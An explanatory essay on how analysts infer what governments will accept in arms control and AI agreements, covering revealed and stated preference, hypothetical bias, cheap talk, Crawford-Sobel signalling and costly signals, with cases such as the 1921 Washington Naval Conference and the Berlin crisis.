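# Revealed and stated preference in judging what an actor will accept in arms control and AI agreements

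## What the question is, and the tools for answering it

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that states build, test or deploy. Before two governments can conclude one, each has to judge which terms the other would sign and keep. A government's own leaders and negotiators know best what it would accept, but they usually gain if the other side guesses wrong. A government that would accept a strict limit does better if its opponent thinks it will only accept a loose one, and a government that plans to cheat benefits from being thought honest. Governments and companies that discuss limits on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty.

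Economists have worked on an easier version of this problem for most of a century. They try to find out what people value, which they can't observe directly, from two kinds of evidence. *Stated preference* is what an actor says it wants or would accept. *Revealed preference* is what an actor's choices among available options imply about what it wants. Both ideas are useful in arms control, though neither works as well there as it does in economics.

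### Reservation points and the bargaining range

An actor's *reservation point* is the worst deal it would still take rather than have no deal. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define the consumer equivalent, the reservation price, as the most a consumer will pay for a product, the price at which she is indifferent between buying and not buying. In a treaty, an actor may give up warheads or grant access to inspectors instead of paying money.

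Suppose states A and B have agreed on everything in a weapon test ban except how many inspections a year B will allow on its territory. A fears cheating and would not sign for fewer than 8. B dislikes having foreigners on its bases and would reject a treaty that required more than 12. Any number from 8 to 12 is at least as good for both as no treaty, and that interval is the *bargaining range*.

If B can persuade A that its limit is 9, A will probably settle for 9, and B avoids three inspections a year. But if B persuades A that its limit is 6, A will conclude that no deal is possible and leave, and both lose a treaty they would have accepted. Suppose B's true limit is 5. No number of inspections is then acceptable to both, but B might still sign for 10, collect whatever A gave in return, and refuse to let the inspectors in. So A has to estimate what B would actually tolerate, which may differ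 a good deal from what B would sign.

### Preference from choice

Revealed preference goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. Consumer theory at the time started from utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed starting from prices and purchases, which an outsider can see. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the basket she bought.

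This only works if her choices hang together, so Samuelson imposed a consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Having once chosen basket X when she could afford basket Y, the shopper must never choose Y at a time when she can afford X. In symbols, suppose she buys X at prices *p* and Y at prices *q*, and write *p*·Y for the cost of basket Y at prices *p*. Then

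if *p*·Y ≤ *p*·X, it must be the case that *q*·X > *q*·Y.

For example, suppose bread costs $2 and cheese $4, and the shopper spends $20 on six loaves and two cheeses. Four loaves and three cheeses would also have cost $20, so she has revealed that she prefers the first basket. The next week bread falls to $1, and she buys four loaves and three cheeses for $16, although the first basket would have cost only $14. She has broken the condition, and an economist can no longer say which basket she prefers. If bread had risen to $5 instead, the first basket would have cost $38 and the second $32. Her switch would then have been consistent with the condition, because she might not have been able to afford the basket she preferred.

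The method needs a lot of information about the options the chooser turned down, and it assumes that her tastes stay the same from one choice to the next. It also has to assume something about what she believed when she chose, and many of the objections to the method start with that assumption. Even under good conditions, a single choice gives only a bound. A shopper who pays $4 for a cheese values it at $4 or more. If state B freely accepts 9 inspections and intends to honour them, its limit is at least 9, but state A still does not know whether B would have accepted 12.

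### Asking people instead

Some things have no market, so purchases cannot reveal what they are worth to people. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, gives the example of wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Before officials reintroduced them, economists wanted to know how much Americans valued merely knowing that a wolf population lived there. There were no wolves yet, and the pleasure of knowing that they exist would not show in people's behaviour even if there were. The same problem arises with removing a dam that is still standing and with a treaty that no one has yet signed.

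The usual solution is contingent valuation, which Davis introduced in 1963, in which researchers describe a good to people and ask what they would pay for it. The method became more important after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on the damage to the Alaskan coast. The obvious worry is that people don't have to pay the amount they name. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*. They have measured it many times since Bohm's first comparison in 1972, typically by making the same offer once as a hypothetical question and once with real money.

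List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, re-examined that evidence and found that some of the earlier conclusions depended on two extreme observations from a single study, which had measured hypothetical and real values by different methods. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies and 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to actual value was still 2.60, but the median was 1.35. The typical overstatement was therefore about a third, and a few very large ones, up to 25-fold, raised the average.

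Later and larger reviews have landed in the same region:

- Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, covered about 130 studies. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, reports their overall gap as almost twofold.
- Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, arrived at a pooled ratio of 1.79, with wide variation between studies.
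- Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, drew 462 observations from 87 studies and found a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41.
- Schmidt and Bijmolt, who looked only at consumer goods and services, found an average overstatement of 21%.

So people do exaggerate, but usually by less than the headline averages suggest. The bias also seems to grow with the sums involved. In the model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, someone who says they would pay $10 will pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 will pay about half that. Part of this pattern must be mechanical, since exaggerated answers tend to be high ones, but Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products. The highest stated value in Murphy and colleagues' data was $301, far below the stakes in nuclear arms control.

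### The reply of Carson and Groves

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011) that much of this literature measures the wrong thing. They call a survey question *consequential* if the respondent believes her answer may influence a decision she cares about, and *inconsequential* otherwise. An inconsequential question gives her no reason to prefer one answer over another, so economic theory predicts nothing about what she will say. Many of the experiments behind the figures above compare real payments with answers to inconsequential questions. Carson and Groves call such tests "completely useless" for judging how people answer consequential ones.

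Their alternative is to treat a consequential answer as behaviour, like a purchase or a vote, and ask what the respondent stood to gain by it. Unlike the bare notion of bias, this predicts the direction of the error. Suppose a charity asks people whether they would donate to a new fund. Saying yes helps to get the fund set up and commits them to nothing, so people overstate. When the collection comes, each can leave the paying to others, so they give less than the fund is worth to them. The true value lies between the survey figure and the donation, so the gap between the two combines both errors. Hunters have an incentive to understate, because a high answer might bring a higher licence fee. Loomis and two co-authors found that deer and elk hunters stated about half of the value implied by their response to actual changes in licence prices.

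There is decent evidence that people answer truthfully when the incentives are right. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) combines four laboratory studies in which the experimenters had set the right answers themselves. In one, every participant would pay $5 if a proposal passed and then receive a sum that was fixed in advance and differed from person to person. Those due more than $5 should vote yes and the others no. Across the four studies, 556 of 603 votes (92.2%) were correct, and many of the errors came where little money was at stake. Outside the laboratory, Loomis cites a Massachusetts town where 50.7% of survey respondents supported a property tax for open space and historic preservation, and 53.5% of voters then approved it.

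The conditions for this result are strict. Poe and Vossler list them: the vote is binding and offers a plain yes or no, everyone must pay if the measure passes, and the vote has no effect on any other offer the voters might later receive. Diplomacy violates the last condition almost by definition. When state B says it could accept 9 inspections, the statement mainly affects what state A proposes next. Because B's answer is so consequential, B has reason to distort it. Carson and Groves hold that even a strategic answer is informative to someone who understands the incentives behind it, but their argument does not justify taking the answer at face value.

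### How much an observation should change one's mind

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a state is willing to accept some limit and keep to it. Call this the state's *type*: what it is really like on the point in question, which others cannot observe. She begins with a prior probability that the state is willing, and then she sees it say or do something. The quantity that matters is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the state is willing than if it is unwilling. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

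odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the prior probability that a state is willing to accept the limit is 30%, or odds of 30 to 70. Its foreign minister then announces that the country supports the limit. Willing states say this 95% of the time, and so do unwilling ones, because it pleases voters and allies and has no downside. The likelihood ratio is 95/95, or 1, so the probability stays at 30%, even though a willing state was almost certain to make the announcement.

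Suppose the state now shuts a production line, which 80% of willing states would do but only 20% of unwilling ones. The ratio is 4. Out of 100 such states, 30 are willing and 24 of those act, while 70 are unwilling and 14 of those act. Of the 38 states that act, 24 are willing, so the probability that this state is willing rises to about 63%. That is a large increase, but it still leaves more than one chance in three that the state is unwilling.

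Inaction is also evidence. If the state had every opportunity to shut the line and kept it open, the ratio is 20/80 and the probability falls from 30% to about 10%. A second act of the same strength would raise the probability from 63% to about 87%, provided that it is separate evidence. If the state closed two production lines because it had run out of money, the second closure adds little evidence to the first.

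Most of the difficulty is in estimating the 20%, which is how often an unwilling state would, for its own reasons, do what this one did. It is fairly easy to imagine why a willing state would do it.

### When the chooser is a government

A government may face a given kind of treaty only once in a generation, whereas a shopper makes hundreds of choices a year. By the next occasion the government has other leaders and other rivals, so an apparent breach of Samuelson's condition may reflect only an election. Survey researchers can make up for thin data by asking more people. Carson and Groves note that a yes-or-no answer shows only whether the respondent's value lies above or below the cost named, so researchers need large samples to get a usable estimate. An analyst who wants to know China's reservation point has only one actor to study and cannot enlarge the sample.

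Arms control also lacks market prices. To judge what a state gave up by scrapping a missile, an analyst has to know what the missile was worth to that state, and a prized weapon may look much like an obsolete one. Economists face a milder form of this problem when they study recreation. Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, studied real visits to wetlands in Iowa, but had to estimate what each one cost, including the value of the traveller's time. The values they inferred from past trips differed from those they inferred from what people said they would do if trips cost more. They observe that economists who trust behaviour blame the survey for such a conflict, while those who trust surveys blame the estimated prices. They seem to favour a third approach, which uses each source to correct the other. *Combining stated and revealed preferences*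 (2025) recommends much the same, and cites evidence that carefully designed surveys help predict what people later choose.

The last difference is that a government, unlike a shopper, may act to mislead whoever is watching. A government that closes a production line knows that foreign intelligence services will see the closure in satellite pictures, and it may close the line to give them a false impression. This lowers the likelihood ratio. Once unwilling states learn that others take a closure as proof of good faith, more of them will close a line they can spare. If 60% of unwilling states would do so instead of 20%, the ratio drops from 4 to 1.33, and the same closure raises the analyst's estimate that the state is willing from 30% to only 36%. Conduct that a government never expected outsiders to see is less likely to be staged, though outsiders then have to find out about it.

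## Why an actor's stated goals carry little information

A government that closes a production line for show at least loses the production line. A government that announces its support for a treaty usually loses nothing, so staged evidence is a worse problem with words than with conduct. The standard argument that such words carry little information has three premises:

- An actor knows its own reservation point, and others don't.
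- The actor gains if others misjudge that point.
- Making the statement costs the actor the same whatever its type.

If all of these conditions hold, every type of speaker makes whichever statement brings the best response, and a listener who understands this learns nothing from the statement. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true.

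In the test-ban example, state A needs at least 8 inspections a year. Suppose state B knows this, and A asks B for its limit, intending to settle for whatever B answers. B will answer 8 if its true limit is 12 or 10, and also if its true limit is 5 and it intends to cheat, so A can't tell these cases apart from the answer.

### Why governments can't simply ask each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that governments can fight wars that leave both sides worse off because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. In his example, two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Fearon argued that misjudging the other side's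 strength or willingness to fight, the cause other writers had given, can't fully explain such wars, because the two sides could talk. German leaders in 1914, for example, could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

Fearon argues that each side wants to avoid war but also wants a good share of the $100, and that wanting a good share gives it a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. He shows this in a model where B may first announce anything it likes, A then chooses how much to demand, and B decides whether to give way or fight. If the announcement affects nobody's payoff, A makes the same demand whatever B announces (Fearon sets aside cases where A picks its demand at random). If some announcement led A to demand less, B would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would have no reason to respond to it.

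On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders. Three days earlier their foreign secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a bluffing Russia would have said much the same thing. Russia was not bluffing, but a statement that an actor is about equally likely to make whether or not it is true has a likelihood ratio near 1. Even when true, it leaves listeners with their earlier belief, which in this case was wrong.

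Governments may also hide their strength or resolve as well as exaggerate it. Fearon describes how Japan, before it attacked Russia in 1904, knew that its forces were better than the Russians thought. Telling the Russians would not have helped, partly because they would not have believed it and partly because explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. In 1914 the German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. A listener therefore can't discount every statement by the same amount, as one might with inflated survey answers.

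Fearon's result depends on the announcement being cheap talk, meaning that it carries no penalty for the speaker. A public commitment that makes backing down more damaging is not cheap talk. Fearon also accepts that reputation can matter when the same states meet often enough in similar disputes.

### What can be said when interests partly agree

In Fearon's model, B wants A to demand less no matter how strong B is. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) states the general rule that cheap talk conveys nothing if every type of speaker ranks the listener's possible responses in the same order. For example, all job applicants want the highest wage, so they all make whatever claim brings it, and the employer pays them all the same. Talk can convey information when different types want different responses.

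Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. Their model is abstract, but it fits a problem that inspectors might face. Suppose part of a military base holds secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. B knows what fraction of the base is truly sensitive; call it *t*. A knows only that *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. B sends a message, and A then exempts a fraction *y* of the base from inspection. A would like to exempt exactly the sensitive part, while B would always like somewhat more. Each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from what it wants:

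A's loss = (*y* − *t*)²

B's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

The number *b* is B's bias, the extra exemption it wants whatever the truth.

B cannot credibly report *t* exactly. If A believed the report, B would add *b* to it. A would learn to subtract *b*, and B would then add more. But B can credibly send vaguer messages. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone), B in effect divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains *t*. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirms the theorem.

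When A hears which interval it is, the best it can do is exempt the fraction at the interval's midpoint. For B to be honest about the interval, a B exactly on the boundary between two of them must not care which it names. Its ideal exemption, *t* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints, and a little algebra shows that each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to

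*Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) gets the same rule from a version in which the listener has the bias.

Suppose *b* is 0.1, so that B wants to hide an extra tenth of the base. The expression comes to 0.4 for two messages, which is allowed, and 1.2 for three, which is not. With two intervals, the equation gives *ℓ* = 0.3, so B can credibly tell A only whether *t* is below or above 0.3. A exempts 15% of the base if B reports that *t* is below 0.3 and 65% if B reports that it is above. If *t* is exactly 0.3, B would like A to exempt 40%, which is equally far from both.

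Even this crude message reduces A's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The claim that little of the base is sensitive runs against B's interest, so it is the more precise of the two and narrows *t* to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the opposite claim.

If the bias *b* is 0.25, the expression for two messages equals 1, so B can't convey any information, even though it still agrees with A that a more sensitive base should get a bigger exemption. With a bias of 0.01, as many as seven messages would be possible. These are upper limits, because however close the two sides' interests are, there is always an equilibrium in which B talks at random and A ignores it, which game theorists call babbling.

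Negotiations usually cover several issues at once, which can make some statements about an actor's goals more credible. *Signaling Games* describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker who can't credibly state the size of either of two quantities can still credibly state which is larger. A might reasonably disbelieve B's claims about how much it dislikes inspections and a cap on missiles, but still believe B when it says that it dislikes inspections more. If B lied about the order, it would win concessions on the issue it cared about less.

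### Reasons not to lie

The premise that an actor gains from being misjudged can also be entirely false, as in an example from Dean. Some villagers can hunt successfully only if all of them take part. Success is worth 1 to each, and each privately knows his own cost of hunting, which may be slightly more than 1. If they can't talk, nobody hunts. Each worries that someone else will stay home, so only those with low costs would risk going, which gives everyone more reason to stay home. If they first announce "yes" or "no" in turn, those with costs below 1 can truthfully say yes, and everyone hunts if all say yes. A villager whose cost is too high gains nothing by falsely saying yes, because the hunt fails without him.

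If an arms treaty were like this hunt, where a cheat gains nothing from other people's restraint, we could believe governments that said they would join if others did. But a state that could secretly keep its missiles while its rival scrapped its own would benefit from falsely saying it would join.

In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) found that rivals can have a reason to be honest even in private threats, which seem the easiest to make without meaning them. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany moved no troops and no voters heard the reply, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

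Trager argues that a threat can be credible because it may provoke the state that receives it. Russia might have responded to a German threat by allying with France, Germany's main enemy, and that alliance would have hurt Germany even if Germany later abandoned Austria. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken such a risk for a bluff. In Trager's model, the message carries no direct penalty and does not change the moves available later, but the target may prepare for war after hearing it. A sender with weak resolve would rather lose the disputed issue than prompt those preparations. Silence becomes harder to interpret, however, because some states that are fully prepared to fight say nothing in the hope of catching the target unprepared, even when a threat would have prevented the war.

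The risk of provoking a rival adds more credibility to refusals than to acceptances. A government that privately tells a rival it will never give up a weapon may set off a build-up, so it has some reason not to say so idly, whereas saying it supports a limit rarely provokes anyone.

Anne Sartori's theory, which Trager summarises, relies on reputation instead. If a state is caught bluffing, others will disbelieve it later, perhaps when it badly needs them to believe it, so states hesitate to mislead others even in private. Trager accepts that such reputations have mattered in history, though he cites several scholars who doubt it. He thinks reputation can't explain the 1876 case, because Germany's reply was too vague for anyone to have caught it in a lie.

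Reservation points pose a similar difficulty. The other side can expose a bluff about war by calling it. But if B insists that it can accept at most 9 inspections and gets a treaty with 9, nobody learns that it would have accepted 12. I suspect that wanting a reputation for honesty does much more to keep actors truthful when they make promises and threats than when they haggle.

### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

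Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested some of these ideas on the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 documents. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, American transcripts of broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said in public, and White House papers recorded how American leaders interpreted these statements. Katagiri and Min classified about 1,900 passages by hand, by whether they showed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. To identify actions, they searched the *New York Times* and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of them, soldiers stopped or detained military convoys and transports. They then checked, week by week, which statements and actions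 were associated with more concern in the White House.

Actions had a larger effect than threats. In the April 2018 preprint's models of statements by senior officials, one more hostile event raised the number of White House documents expressing a belief in Soviet resolve by 12 to 15% in the long run. One more private threat raised it by 5 to 8%, and public threats had no effect distinguishable from zero.

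Private statements are more informative than public ones, which is surprising because a leader who threatens in public has more to lose by backing down. Katagiri and Min think the reason is that public statements are noisier. The transcripts contain over 10,000 Soviet items on Berlin, many of them meant for allies or the Soviet public, and their tone varied more than the private messages did. Even a dramatic public act can seem meant for another audience. When the United States put its forces on worldwide alert during the 1973 Middle East war, many Soviet leaders concluded that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

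The study measures what the White House believed, some of which may have been false. A spike in worried memos in the same week as a hostile cable also doesn't prove that the cable caused the spike, particularly since officials filter what they read. Keren Yarhi-Milo has examined this filtering in leaders and intelligence services. Still, the result is evidence against the simple claim that statements have no effect if they require no sacrifice to make. But it concerns threats, which Trager would expect to be the most informative kind of talk.

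### Have analysts become too sceptical?

Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, argue that American officials have repeatedly been too slow to take rival leaders at their word. Vladimir Putin published a long essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians in the summer of 2021, but analysts weren't convinced that he would invade until they had specific intelligence about his military plans. During the 2010s, Chinese leaders called for self-reliance in semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Many analysts dismissed this because they assumed China would not bear the costs. China then adopted sweeping industrial policies, accepted products that were merely good enough, and eventually made its own 7-nanometre chips.

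Bick and Potter think leaders are fairly reliable about their ultimate aims but unreliable about timing and methods. They note that days before the invasion, Putin told the German chancellor he would pull troops back.

I find this partly convincing. The main examples are statements that came true, and we would need to know how often leaders say similar things and then do nothing. Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin in November 1958 and had withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May. He issued another in June 1961, and by November his government was proposing a compromise. Knowing a leader's ultimate aim is also not enough to know his reservation point. An analyst could be certain that China wanted to make its own chips and still have no idea what it would accept in exchange for going more slowly.

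In the Chinese example, the calls for self-reliance are more believable because they were meant largely for a domestic audience rather than for foreign analysts. Beijing presumably wanted its own officials and companies to act on the calls, which they could do only if they took them seriously.

### The Washington Naval Conference

A clear example is the naval arms conference that opened in Washington in November 1921. As the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (the largest warships, chiefly battleships), scrap many that they had, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. According to the National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's naval planners then demanded a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one, while the American planners would allow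 no more than 60%. Judging by these positions, no ratio was acceptable to both sides.

The Americans, however, were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. The State Department and the Army jointly funded a small code-breaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, a history column, his staff broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. These included Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, which showed that Japan would accept 10:6 if it had to. Hughes could therefore hold out for 10:6 without much fear of wrecking the conference, and Japan accepted it. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives the final ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

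Both histories come from institutions with an interest in code-breaking's reputation. Hughes also had other sources. Mark Munson, a US Navy officer, writes that American collectors in Tokyo sent over a thousand pages of reports a month, on topics including naval ratios and Pacific fortifications. The decrypts probably mattered most for the exact figure, which a naval attaché would have struggled to learn through conversation.

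Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a clause in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to add to their fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A fleet fights badly far from a defended base, so the clause made a smaller Japanese navy more effective in its own waters. Katō also had less to lose from a limit than Japan's public demand implied. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that he saw that a treaty could benefit Japan by forcing the Americans to shrink their fleet too.

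Japan's reservation point depended on the freeze on fortifications as well as the ratio. It would accept 10:6 with the freeze, and might well have rejected 10:6 without it. Some Americans at the time thought the ratio had never mattered to Japan, and *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, a hostile article of April 1922 republished by Teaching American History, called the argument over it "a cloud of dust" that concealed Japan's real objective. But the ratio did matter to Japan, which would have preferred 10:7 if it could have got it.

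Tokyo's cables were informative, even though it could have written 10:7 in them as easily as 10:6, because Tokyo wrote them for its own delegates and wanted those delegates to know its position exactly. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the bias between writer and reader was therefore small. A government that would have walked out over 10:6 had no reason to authorise it in secret. Had Tokyo suspected that Hughes was reading the cables, it could have sent false instructions, and the cables would have been no more informative than Katō's speeches.

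Secret messages can also be unreliable evidence because officials bargain with their own colleagues and have reasons to mislead them. British code-breakers read the Japanese traffic at the next big naval conference, in London in 1930. Early on, the naval authorities in Tokyo cabled the delegates to demand firmness. Near the end, the delegates cabled the foreign minister that they were willing to compromise. Someone who had intercepted only the first cable would have judged Japan less flexible than it turned out to be.

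In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Hughes could learn from the decrypts of 1921 what the Japanese government of the day would sign, but not what later governments would be willing to keep.

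## How costly action can show what an actor wants

Hughes could read Japan's cables in 1921, but most negotiators see only what the other side lets them see. A government that would accept a limit therefore needs a way to prove it. It can do something that a government with other aims would be unwilling to do, which political scientists call a *costly signal*. The name is slightly misleading, because even a very expensive act may prove nothing if a government with other aims would do it too.

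### Separating the sincere from the insincere

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly action can reveal something others can't observe directly, using a model of the job market. Weak applicants are worth 1 to an employer and strong applicants are worth 2. Employers can't tell which is which, but they can see how much schooling each applicant has. Schooling teaches nothing useful in the model, but each unit of it costs a weak applicant 1 and a strong applicant only 0.5, because strong applicants find it easier.

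Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Passing for a strong applicant is then worth an extra 1. The schooling costs a strong applicant 0.75, so she gets it. It would cost a weak applicant 1.5, so he doesn't bother. An act separates the two types only if both of these hold:

sincere actor: gain from being believed > cost of the act

insincere actor: gain from being believed < cost of the act

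Now suppose a unit of schooling costs everyone 1. If employers require 0.9 units, all the applicants get them, and if they require 1.5, none do. The likelihood ratio is 1 whatever amount employers require, so they learn nothing from an applicant's schooling.

The same goes for arms control. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to state B, whether or not it plans to cheat. Either way, B would scrap a warship worth 9 to it and keep one worth 12, so its choice doesn't show whether it plans to cheat. Letting foreign inspectors live outside a missile factory can show this. An honest B might lose 4 in secrets and inconvenience, while a cheating B might lose 15 because the inspectors would find its illegal missiles, so only an honest B would accept the inspectors.

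An honest state and a cheat can also differ in how much they gain from being believed. If being believed were worth 12 to the honest state and 8 to the cheat, only the honest state would take an action that cost each of them 10. But the cheat often has more to gain. In that case, if the action costs both the same, raising the cost deters the honest state first.

Governments with different aims rarely divide cleanly into those that take a costly action and those that don't, so the action is usually evidence of what a government wants but doesn't settle the question. A missing signal can also be ambiguous. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To showed that when observers have some other information about the senders, the best types may skip a signal that middling types send. For example, a country with a long record of openness might see no need for a gesture that a less trusted country would make.

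### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A *signal* gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. An *index* is evidence that observers believe because they think the actor could not have produced it for show, or probably did not. Katō's speeches at Washington were signals, but Tokyo's secret instructions to him were an index, at least as long as Tokyo didn't know that Hughes was reading them.

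A costly signal lies somewhere between the two. The sender wants others to see it, but observers believe it for much the same reason they believe an index, because a liar would have had trouble producing it. Jervis was puzzled that governments so often send signals that don't seem to meet this standard. He noted that President Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and did little for the American military position. Part of the explanation may be that signals can be costly in more ways than scholars had recognised.

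### Four ways of paying

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal. A leader can *tie hands*, by arranging to suffer later if he goes back on his word, or *sink costs*, by spending something now that he can't get back. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

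| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks its word pays |
| Sunk costs | Now | No |
| Instalment costs | Later | No |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender who keeps its word gets something back |

In April 2022 the United States publicly promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The announcement required almost nothing of the government, but it ties the government's hands because a later test would be embarrassing. In principle, tying hands fits Spence's condition very well, because a sincere sender expects never to face the penalty. However, it is difficult to make the penalty big enough to matter to an insincere sender.

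When President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, he was offering a sunk cost, because the government could not recover the shells once workers had dismantled them. A sunk cost doesn't change how attractive the sender's later choices are, so it can only reveal what the sender wants, whereas tying hands can also change what the sender will do. Martin (2010) observes in *International Institutions* that scholars often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated them.

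Quek illustrates instalment costs with a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining it each year is an instalment cost. In arms control, a state that agrees to host inspectors for a decade also takes on an instalment cost. Unlike a sunk cost, an instalment cost carries the risk that the sender will stop paying, so the sender may need to tie its hands as well.

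Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. They are expensive to build, but they reduce a country's losses if it goes to war, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that Khrushchev received this report, among others, just before he wrote his letter of 26 October 1962 proposing a settlement. The Arak reactor is an arms control example. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete. If Iran kept to the deal, it would get foreign help to build a redesigned reactor that made less plutonium.

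In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either of his two kinds of signal. They do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has made retreat very painful may end up fighting over something he would otherwise have given up. Fearon admitted that real leaders do sometimes bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, built a model that allows bluffing by treating mobilisation as a mix of both signals. Calling up troops costs money whatever happens next, and it makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning.

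### What people make of the costs

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not leave a disputed territory. Each participant learned about only one kind of cost, and Quek set it at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at 10. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

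| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With three of the mechanisms, a small cost was no more convincing than none, perhaps because people take it as a sign that the sender could not face a bigger one. The fourth, reducible costs, raised credibility even when the costs were small. Quek concludes that all four mechanisms can work when costs are high, but this slightly overstates the evidence for instalment costs, because the difference between the ratings at costs of 0 and 10 was not statistically significant.

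The first column shows threats with a cost of 0. These are the same threat in every experiment, yet the average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the scenario described the absence of a cost. That gap is nearly three times the effect of tying hands at the highest level. Comparisons within a row are sound, but comparisons between rows may depend heavily on wording.

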